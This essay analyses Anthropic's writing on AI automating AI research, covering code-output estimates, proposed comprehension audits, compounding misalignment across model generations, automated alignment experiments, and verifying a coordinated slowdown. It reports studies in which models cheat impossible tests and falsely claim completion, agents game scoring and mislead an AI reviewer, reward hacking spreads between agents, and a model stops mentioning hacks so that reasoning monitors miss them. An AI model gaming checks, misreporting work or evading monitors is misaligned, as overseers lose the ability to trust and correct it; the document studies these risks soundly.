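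The judge preferred the step proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, the figure was 64%. With only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had gone badly, and a poor choice is much easier to beat. Neither figure therefore means that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. A club chess player shown only a grandmaster's blunders could often suggest a better move, but would still lose to the grandmaster. Favaro and Clark say the test isn't a like-for-like comparison.

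In a footnote, Anthropic also reports a check on whether the judge favoured Claude. It ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge did not always side with Claude, although a smaller bias remains possible.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how Claude might do across all of a researcher's decisions. This estimate assumes that Claude wins 64% of the time when the researcher has gone wrong and 20% when the researcher has chosen well. If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, Claude would win about 24% of the time overall (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). It would win half the time only if researchers went wrong at about two-thirds of their decisions. The true figure could be quite different, because both sets leave out the ordinary decisions in between.

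The judge's hindsight also affects both results. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had been unproductive in the first set and had worked in the second, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestions. This probably overstated Claude's performance in the first set and understated it in the second.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the 51% and 64% as the share of the time that Claude "matched the human's judgment". The experiment supports a comparison between models, since each faced the same difficult moments and the newer one did better. It was not a fair contest between Claude and the researchers, though a reader of that sentence would think it was. A researcher who is stuck might well want Claude's opinion, but one who routinely followed it would replace a lot of good decisions with worse ones.

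### What eight times as much code means

The eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the real gain, as Favaro and Clark admit, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the real gain. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

Kwa began with a standard economic formula, in which research output depends on both code and everything else that researchers do:

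research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the middle of the estimates people gave when asked. If code grows eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, output grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a certain degree, but the gain in research output stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 even if that assumption is wrong. If code is a poor replacement, researchers who can code faster will spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times more productive for total code to grow eightfold. If code is a good replacement, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of about five times per hour is enough. The gain in research output drops to between 2.3 and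 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth what it used to be. Kwa gives three reasons why the gain could be below twofold:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for that would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the gain in output to about two.
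- People may ask for code that is barely useful, such as a tool for visualising a project's tasks, because it now costs them so little.
- People may spend too much time on code because writing it with AI is fun.

Kwa still thinks the gain is probably more than twofold, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, gives these problems more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, then Anthropic was producing only around 2.5 times as much real code. By Kwa's formula, the gain would then be about 1.6. Rush also doubts that any single measure can show what is happening this early. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, makes a related point about its analysis of OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent. The time engineers would have needed to write the same code by hand is an upper limit on the time AI saved them, because without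 AI they would have built less or built differently.

Even a 2.8-fold gain for researchers would fall short of Anthropic's acceleration threshold. Kwa estimates that such a gain would speed up progress about 1.8 times, and that doubling the pace would take about a 3.5-fold gain. He uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that also counts computing power. The estimate fits Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling. METR later studied that question from inside the company.

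For review, the raw eightfold increase in code matters more than the discounted figure. Someone still has to check wordy code, and code of little value can still break something or open a security hole. If Anthropic got 2.5 times the research from eight times the code, each unit of research came with about three times as much code to check. The sceptics' corrections raise this ratio. Kwa sees a possible vicious circle in which researchers become too busy to read code and the code then gets longer.

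### Comprehension audits

Code review finds faults and, as Wang notes, also spreads an understanding of the code through the team. People stop gaining that understanding when machines review the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic says nobody keeps a complete picture of Claude Code's codebase in their head. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An employee quoted in the essay described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

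In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed testing whether people at AI companies still understand what they are building. They note that by August 2026 Anthropic described Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work. On the scale Anthropic used, this means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, though a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

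A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. An auditor, ideally from outside the company but with long-term access to it, picks a piece of work such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible for it get too little notice to learn the work from scratch. They answer questions in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.

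At least one of the people who approved the work must be able to explain each important part of the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions. They also need a good grasp of the results. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because the industry doesn't understand that well enough. The auditor is checking what people understood when they approved the work, so anything they learned the night before the audit shouldn't count.

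The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company must hold back any system that depends on the work, even from internal use, until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, which should make them less likely to hide what they don't know.

Auditors need to examine only a sample. If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. When only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at catching a single dangerous change.

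Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace these audits. Nobody has shown that AI can reliably keep other AI safe, and they know of no frontier company that puts into practice the research methods for supervising models stronger than their supervisors. An AI reviewer is also software that people must understand before they can rely on it. They think a person's approval means little if the person doesn't understand what they are approving. They would keep requiring human understanding until a company could make a strong case that dropping the requirement was safe.

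The Claude Code team would presumably answer that understanding is not the goal. Wang calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise way of asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That seems right for an ordinary product, and the team's falling rate of reversals supports it. The argument is weaker for research on the models, because the researchers have to judge whether the checks still work. If they understand neither the work nor the checks, they have no independent reason to stop when the AI reviewers report no problems.

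Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people were paying less attention by comparing pull requests in more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. The typical regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code in the later period. Among the changes that people reviewed, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their 2024 level where there were signs of AI use, and to 46% where there were none.

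However, people other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, much as before. Reviewers may have left fewer comments per line because they paid less attention, or because the code was wordier or cleaner. Open-source projects also work differently from frontier companies, none of which publishes measures of how well its staff understand their agents' work.

The audits themselves would take little time. A trial of 22 would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting setting up access. The number of audits needed does not rise with the amount of code, so the meetings would not become another bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law describes. But staff would have to be ready to explain anything they had approved, which takes more time as output grows. If agents produce work faster than people can learn it, the company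 must slow down or fail its audits. Bodkin and colleagues intend this constraint, but it is also the main reason a company in a race might refuse the audits.

No company had tried the audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them. They suggest a trial in which failing an audit would not yet oblige the company to stop anything. The trial would mainly test whether auditors agree with one another and measure what the process costs. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors found no gaps, the trial would not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting gaps in their understanding.

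## The essay on losing control across model generations

A flaw that reviewers miss in an ordinary program usually damages only that program, but a missed flaw in an AI system may carry forward if that system builds the next one. Favaro and Clark discuss this danger in the last of their three futures, where AI systems build their own successors. They describe one path on which alignment gets solved and another on which it gets steadily worse, and add that people might not be able to tell which path they were on.

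### The arguments behind the three possibilities

In the good scenario, the models solve alignment themselves. They would already have to be aligned well enough to work on the problem honestly. They would also need enough research judgement to find solutions that people have missed, an ability Claude still lacked in June 2026. Their solutions would have to work on a successor more capable than the model that devised them, and then on the successor after that.

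Favaro and Clark add a fallback, in which models that could not solve alignment would be wise enough to halt development. But a model would halt only if it noticed that it had failed. Even then, its developers could give the job to a different model, and a competitor's model might carry on anyway. Halting could mean only that the model declines to build its successor, which leaves the decision with people. If the model instead stops its developers from going ahead, it is already out of their control, however good its reasons.

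The bad path takes up one sentence in the essay, which can be spelled out as an argument:

1. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions.
2. A model that builds its successor can pass some of this on, through the training data it writes, the tests it designs or the code it changes.
3. Each generation adds more misalignment than people and models remove.
4. People understand each generation less well than the last.
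5. So misalignment becomes more frequent and harder to understand, until people lose control.

Few people dispute the first premise. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task 29% of the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from the two companies' own documents. Models are more likely to cheat when a task is impossible, so the figures don't measure how often they do it in ordinary work. Favaro and Clark call misalignment rare there.

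The second premise is plausible and doesn't require a model to intend anything, since a careless shortcut in a safety test could be enough. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Favaro and Clark say only that misalignment "could compound", and don't explain how or estimate how fast.

The essay's remaining possibility is that people don't know which path they are on, which could be true on either path. To find out, they would need tools that measure alignment in systems more capable than themselves. They would have to build those tools, use them and check that they worked before the models advanced further. If they couldn't, they might stop a process that was going well or continue one that was going badly.

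### A toy model of compounding

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its tasks, and each new generation multiplies that rate by *m*. This multiplier combines everything that makes the problem worse with everything people and models do to fix it. After *g* generations:

rate = 0.1% × *m*^*g*

| Generation | Rate if *m* = 1.5 | Rate if *m* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
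| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.034% |
| 5 | 0.76% | 0.017% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.003% |

By the tenth generation, the model misbehaves in about one task in 17 on the bad path and one in 35,000 on the good path. After one generation, though, both rates are tiny and differ only by a factor of about two.

Suppose testers give the old model and the new one 10,000 tasks each. They should see about 10 failures from the old model, and either 15 or 7 from the new one. A rise from 10 to 15 has a standard error of about five, so chance could easily produce it. They would need about 40,000 tasks per model for the rise to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. Detecting the fall to 0.07% with the same confidence would take about 76,000. Running that many tasks is feasible for short questions but very expensive if each task takes an agent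 several days.

Waiting makes the difference easier to detect, because by the third generation the rates differ tenfold and 10,000 tasks are more than enough. But by then the developer has built three more models, and one of them may be running the tests.

All this assumes that the tests catch every failure. Tests that always miss half the failures would still show the right trend, because they would halve every count. The trend becomes misleading when the tests miss a larger share with each generation. In the next table, misbehaviour grows by 50% each generation, while the share the tests catch falls by 40%.

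| Generation | True rate | Share the tests catch | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 60% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 22% | 0.073% |
| 5 | 0.76% | 8% | 0.059% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.035% |

The testers see steady improvement while the models get steadily worse. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong number more precisely. If the share caught changes by a factor *d* each generation, the measured rate falls whenever *m* × *d* is below 1. For that to happen with *m* at 1.5, the share caught would have to fall by more than a third every generation, which is a steep loss.

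In real development, the multiplier would change from one generation to the next, and a company that saw the rate climbing would presumably stop to repair the model. The toy model also counts every failure equally, although one severe failure could matter more than thousands of small ones.

Some evidence shows that a multiplier below 1 is possible, at least for failures people can measure. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built an automated loop that attacks a model, trains it to resist the successful attacks and keeps the new version only if it is safer without losing much ability. The average success rate of a kind of attack the loop had never used fell from 86% to 31% across four models. But the evaluation method stayed fixed and the loop was not trying to make the models more capable, so the experiment did not test whether the evaluation would still work on a smarter model.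 Zheng and colleagues also warn that safety training for one version of a model does not necessarily carry over to the next, which is why they repeat it.

### The April experiment

The good path requires AI that can do alignment research. The essay's main evidence that AI can do this is an April 2026 experiment in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who describe the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, designed it as a small version of the problem people would face in supervising models smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the researcher must use those labels to train a stronger model to perform as well as it would have with correct ones.

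The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one had four billion. Both were small enough that each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. As a hypothetical example, if the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, recovering 23% of the gap would mean about 65% accuracy, and recovering 97% would mean about 79%.

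The two researchers spent their week tuning four published methods. The nine agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, needed less than five days and cost about $22 an hour each. They shared their findings and code with one another. One of their methods kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched the way the strong model already grouped the data. It recovered 75%. Wen and colleagues call the idea "alien", though they could still understand it.

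The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their answers to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On maths problems, they found that the most common answer was often right, so they could ignore the weak model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system.

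The winning method also worked on maths and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it, so the 97% was not simply the product of cheating. Another leading method worked on maths but failed on code. Still, when agents look for ways around the scoring of an alignment problem, their behaviour is a small-scale example of the danger described in the argument for compounding misalignment.

Wen and colleagues took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap between the small models and tested it at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's own judgements well enough, and had not yet tried richer ways of doing so. The 97% remains a finding about two small models, though one failed attempt with one method doesn't prove that the agents'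 ideas cannot scale.

Wen and colleagues' larger ambition is for agents to find a general way for a weak supervisor to train a stronger model. Researchers could then apply it to alignment problems that have no clear score. People would spend less time proposing and running experiments and more time designing measures that agents can't easily game.

People had also helped steer the search in April by starting each agent on a different, loosely worded approach. When the agents chose their own approaches, they converged on a few ideas and did worse. Clark wrote about the experiment that month in the newsletter Import AI (2026), saying that "the true question" was when machines could effectively propose their own research directions, which would remove the only meaningful role people had played.

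### One model aligning a stronger one

A follow-up in August suggested that this role was already shrinking. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents did no better in 30 runs that started from an idea written by an experienced safety researcher than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

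The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of about 150 attempts.

The team then had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, which was closer to the situation in the essay than the April experiment. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

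This is evidence for the good path, since a weaker model did much of the alignment work on a stronger one. But the step was small, because the two models score 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 wrote training data but did not build the model. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a real successor would probably undergo.

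Cheating was less common than one might expect from the April results. In the work on small models, monitors caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported as a winner. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same training, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved proposals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that these agents were not trying very hard to escape detection.

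The essay also raises the concern that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, even if it never stops improving. Agents were able to test hundreds of fixes because each training run took about half an hour, but more serious failures may show up only after days of work. In the toy model, slower progress on alignment would tend to raise the multiplier as the models became more powerful.

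### How honest agents could still get it wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that handing alignment research to AI could fail even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which people first confirm that one agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. That agent then helps show that its successor isn't scheming, and the process repeats with each new agent. At each step, the people and agents estimate how likely the new agent is to be scheming. The danger is that one of these estimates is far too low.

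The argument begins with the difficulty of testing whether a very powerful system is safe. Nobody can safely put such a system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers must use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from these. Experts disagree about such judgements and can all be wrong in the same direction. Capabilities research is easier in this respect because a developer can usually test directly whether a model has improved.

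The next problem is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. These numbers are illustrative. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of a model share blind spots, as they do in code review.

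They also expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training a model to win people's approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Some of the remaining mistakes may be ones no human colleague would make, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. Reviewers will have far more research to read, and some of it may rest on arguments that no person can follow. If errors become harder to spot with every generation, this matches the case in the toy model where the tests catch less each time.

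Other sciences recover from bad judgement by trying again. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. With a powerful AI system, researchers may not discover their error until the system is deployed, when it may be too late to try again.

One reply is to give agents only problems that have a clear score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept Bowkis and colleagues' distinction and call their own work comparatively safe, because they can use a benchmark to check whether a fix has worked. That is a good answer for the ten problems they studied, but someone still has to judge how far results from a deception benchmark for today's models apply to a far more capable successor. An ordinary training run easily revealed that the April method failed on Sonnet 4, but nobody has a similarly easy way to find out how a superhuman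 system would behave when it had the chance to take control.

Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often such errors would occur, so their argument establishes a risk but not its size. They accept that human alignment research also contains undetected errors. They propose experiments to make automation safer rather than abandoning it. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help.

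### Whether people can hand over the last of the work

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) makes a more basic objection. Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, thinks AI assistance is sensible but calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". If people build an AI to do all future alignment research and then step away, building that AI is their last piece of alignment work. If they have failed to align it, they will have no further chance to correct it. They must therefore still solve the hard problem of alignment for that AI before handing the research over.

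A defender could answer that the system need not be perfect. If it reliably removes more errors than it adds, the multiplier is below 1 and a slightly flawed start improves over time. This is reasonable, but before stepping away, people would have to know that the multiplier was below 1 and would stay there. The toy model shows that they might learn little about this from one generation.

People could instead stay involved and approve each step. Conitzer doubts that this would work if the process became very fast or the decisions very complex. The essay compares the situation to a judge deciding on bail after an AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. Judges may already be reluctant to overrule a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, and overruling a superhuman one that argues its successor is safe would be much harder. Yet Conitzer thinks people need to be involved to judge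 well. The last two years brought new kinds of safety failure that Conitzer is not sure anyone had clearly foreseen. If recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway, automated alignment research would be better than nothing, but relying on it would be a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

Conitzer also thinks people have no shared idea of what they are preparing for. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that members were imagining very different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, and others pictured systems that run factories and robots but still think in terms people can follow. Still others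 expected systems whose thinking people could no more follow than a dog could follow a choice between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey. In that last case, people could give an AI little useful guidance on its plans, even if it consulted them.

Conitzer is only partly right to read Favaro and Clark as expecting something fairly tame. They do write that self-improvement alone would not immediately change how industry, societies or markets work, but that passage is about bottlenecks in the wider world, such as the years it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects. Shortly before it, they say that a self-improving model could come to dominate the world as its abilities surpass people's. They admit they don't have good intuitions about such a world, which is close to Conitzer's own complaint.

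### Cheating that spreads between agents

None of these arguments includes a measurement of whether bad behaviour passes from one AI system to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report the problem if it could not solve it.

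With the main model tested, a small OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also put one cheating agent into networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, or about 1.4 times per round. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%.

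That growth looks like a small version of the bad path, but it happened among copies of one model whose weights never changed. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Another experiment comes closer to a handover. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had not. Most of that gap disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, and the figures were then 39% and 32%.

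A successor could still learn the habit if its developers trained it on records containing accepted cheats. Vaid trained no models and leaves that question open. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid cites other researchers who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

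The results matter most for the "virtual lab" of agents that Favaro and Clark imagine. A developer who tests each agent alone could miss behaviour that appears only in a group. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* similarly found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Developers often look for cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but training can make this evidence unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut.

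Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacking cases that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

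If the signs in the solutions track the true amount of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were roughly 126 at the end. The model openly mentioned about 89 of the first 100 but only about 80 of the later 126. Someone who monitored hacking through the written reasoning would have seen it fall by about 10% while it actually rose by about 26%. This is the same pattern as in the toy model's second table, but within a single training run.

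Google's run was small and was not part of training any model the company released. It followed one model through training, so it cannot show whether a successor would inherit the model's silence about hacking or whether monitors would miss more with each generation. Google's researchers found the problem because they could also examine the solutions for signs of hacking. That check would not be available if the only evidence of misbehaviour were in the reasoning.

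## The essay on slowing down and checking that others do

If people can't tell whether each new model is better aligned than the last, more time between models would help. At the end of their essay, Favaro and Clark write that effectively slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing", because it would give alignment research and society time to keep up. But they also think a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. So they want a slowdown that all the leading developers join, with each able to check that the others are slowing down too.

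### What Anthropic committed itself to

The proposal contains statements of very different strength.

| Kind of statement | What Favaro and Clark write | What it asks of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Anthropic will organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies "in the coming months", and publish what comes out | A public result, with a loose date |
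| Research plan | The Anthropic Institute will do research with others, and take action, to help build the systems that a credible slowdown needs | Work, but no particular product or date |
| Expectation | If those systems existed, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too | Nothing until the others act |
| Wish | The world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development | Nothing specific |

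The expectation is the closest Favaro and Clark come to saying that Anthropic would stop. It applies only if the checking systems exist, the other developers slow down, and Anthropic can confirm that they have. Even then, "expect" leaves the company free to decide otherwise. Favaro and Clark also don't say who counts as near the frontier, so the expectation might no longer apply if a single developer a few months behind refused to slow down.

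The essay says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it doesn't suggest an answer to any of these. It also doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, which already had a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. That threshold would have been an awkward trigger because Anthropic found it hard to apply, but it would have given other companies something definite to accept or amend. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic did not answer when a reporter asked how the pause would work.

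Other writers have been more specific. *Coordinated pausing*, an older paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, ties a pause to tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and the other developers would pause related work. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would instead set thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research or into putting existing AI to use. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, so this is much milder than a pause.

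The June essay leaves open the harder question of whether governments or companies should hold the power to slow an intelligence explosion, which the Anthropic Institute had asked in its May agenda. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision to the industry, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to regulate and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could be sincere and still be a poor judge of when everyone should stop.

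### Detecting a run and verifying that there is none

An inspector needs only one good piece of evidence to detect a secret training run, but verifying a pause requires a search so thorough that finding nothing is good evidence that no secret run is happening. Favaro and Clark think even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival is cheating on a pause, and monitoring catches 70% of cheats. If the monitors find nothing, the chance that the rival is cheating is still about 7% (0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8)). If they find nothing on five such rivals, the chance that at least one is cheating is about 30%. To lower the chance for a single rival to 1%, the monitors would have to catch 96% of cheats.

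A training run is harder to find than a missile silo. A silo is a large structure with a recognisable shape, a fixed location and a single purpose. A training run is a computation that can take place in an ordinary data centre and leave nothing to photograph once it ends. The developer can also split it into stages or move the finished model elsewhere as a file.

Finding a data centre doesn't show whether a company is using it to train a frontier model, because the same chips, engineers and electricity can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. An inspector who finds 50,000 busy chips learns only that the company could be training a frontier model.

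A company also gains more from cheating when the others comply. Some extra secret work gains it little while every developer is racing, but a company that carries on when the others stop could take the lead, and that lead could keep growing if its models speed up its research.

### A slowdown between two developers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can realistically slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

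The scores below are invented, and higher is better. Developers A and B have agreed to slow down, but either can secretly keep racing. In the lower half of the table, a cheat has a 50% chance of being caught early. If that happens, the other developer starts racing again and both score 1.

| Checks | A's choice | If B slows | If B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| None | Race | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |
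| Half of cheats caught | Slow | A 3, B 3 | A 0.5, B 2.5 |
| Half of cheats caught | Race | A 2.5, B 0.5 | A 1, B 1 |

If A can't check whether B has slowed down, A scores higher by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and score 1 each, though they would have scored 3 each if both had slowed.

With checks, A scores only 2.5 on average by racing when B has slowed, so A does better to keep the agreement. But if A expects B to race, A should still race. Verification can therefore sustain a slowdown once each developer expects the other to slow, but they need some other reason to start.

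How good the checks must be depends on the prize. If a successful cheat is worth *w*, and the other scores stay the same, keeping the agreement pays when the chance of being caught is above:

(*w* − 3) / (*w* − 1)

When the prize is 4, catching a third of cheats is enough. A prize of 10 requires catching 78%, and a prize of 100 requires 98%. If the incentive to cheat is "enormous", as Favaro and Clark say, fairly good monitoring may not be enough without penalties. The checks must also work quickly, because catching a cheat is much less useful once the cheat has a model that the others can't match.

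Some developers may not think like this. Anthropic's stated expectation implies that it would rather slow down together with its rivals than get ahead of them. Such a company might value racing while the others slow at only 2, and to slow down it would need reassurance that its rivals were slowing too, rather than the threat of being caught. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic is such a company, because one that wanted to win could have written the same sentence.

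### The comparison with the missile treaty

Favaro and Clark's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, agreeing to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and watched missiles being destroyed.

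Inspectors had an easier job under the treaty than they would have with AI. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so any such missile was a violation after the deadline. An AI slowdown would leave most chips running and forbid only some uses of them. The treaty also began with two governments that each controlled their own arsenal, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover competing companies in several countries.

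One part of the treaty is closer to the AI problem, because inspectors had to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity. The Soviet Union was allowed to keep making the SS-25, a long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one from the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory at Votkinsk and could scan what came out of the gates. This is a useful precedent for stationing inspectors on site, but they had only one factory to watch, and a missile has to leave through the gate in a very large container, whereas a trained model can be sent over a cable.

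Favaro and Clark say such regimes took decades to build and that "We don't have that long". The treaty took about six years to negotiate, though it drew on earlier agreements and on satellites that had been photographing missile sites since the 1960s. Much of the delay was political, and the talks moved quickly once Soviet leaders accepted intrusive inspections. So a system for verifying an AI slowdown might not take decades to build if governments wanted it badly enough, but the technical groundwork would already have to be in place when they did.

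The treaty's inspections stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The two governments had a joint commission for disputes but no neutral judge, and they never settled the matter. The United States withdrew in 2019. Five years would be far too long for a dispute over AI, so it matters a great deal that Favaro and Clark's proposal has no adjudicator.

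Treaties with many members may be better models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of an AI moratorium, borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical treaty is arguably the closest model for AI, since many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses.

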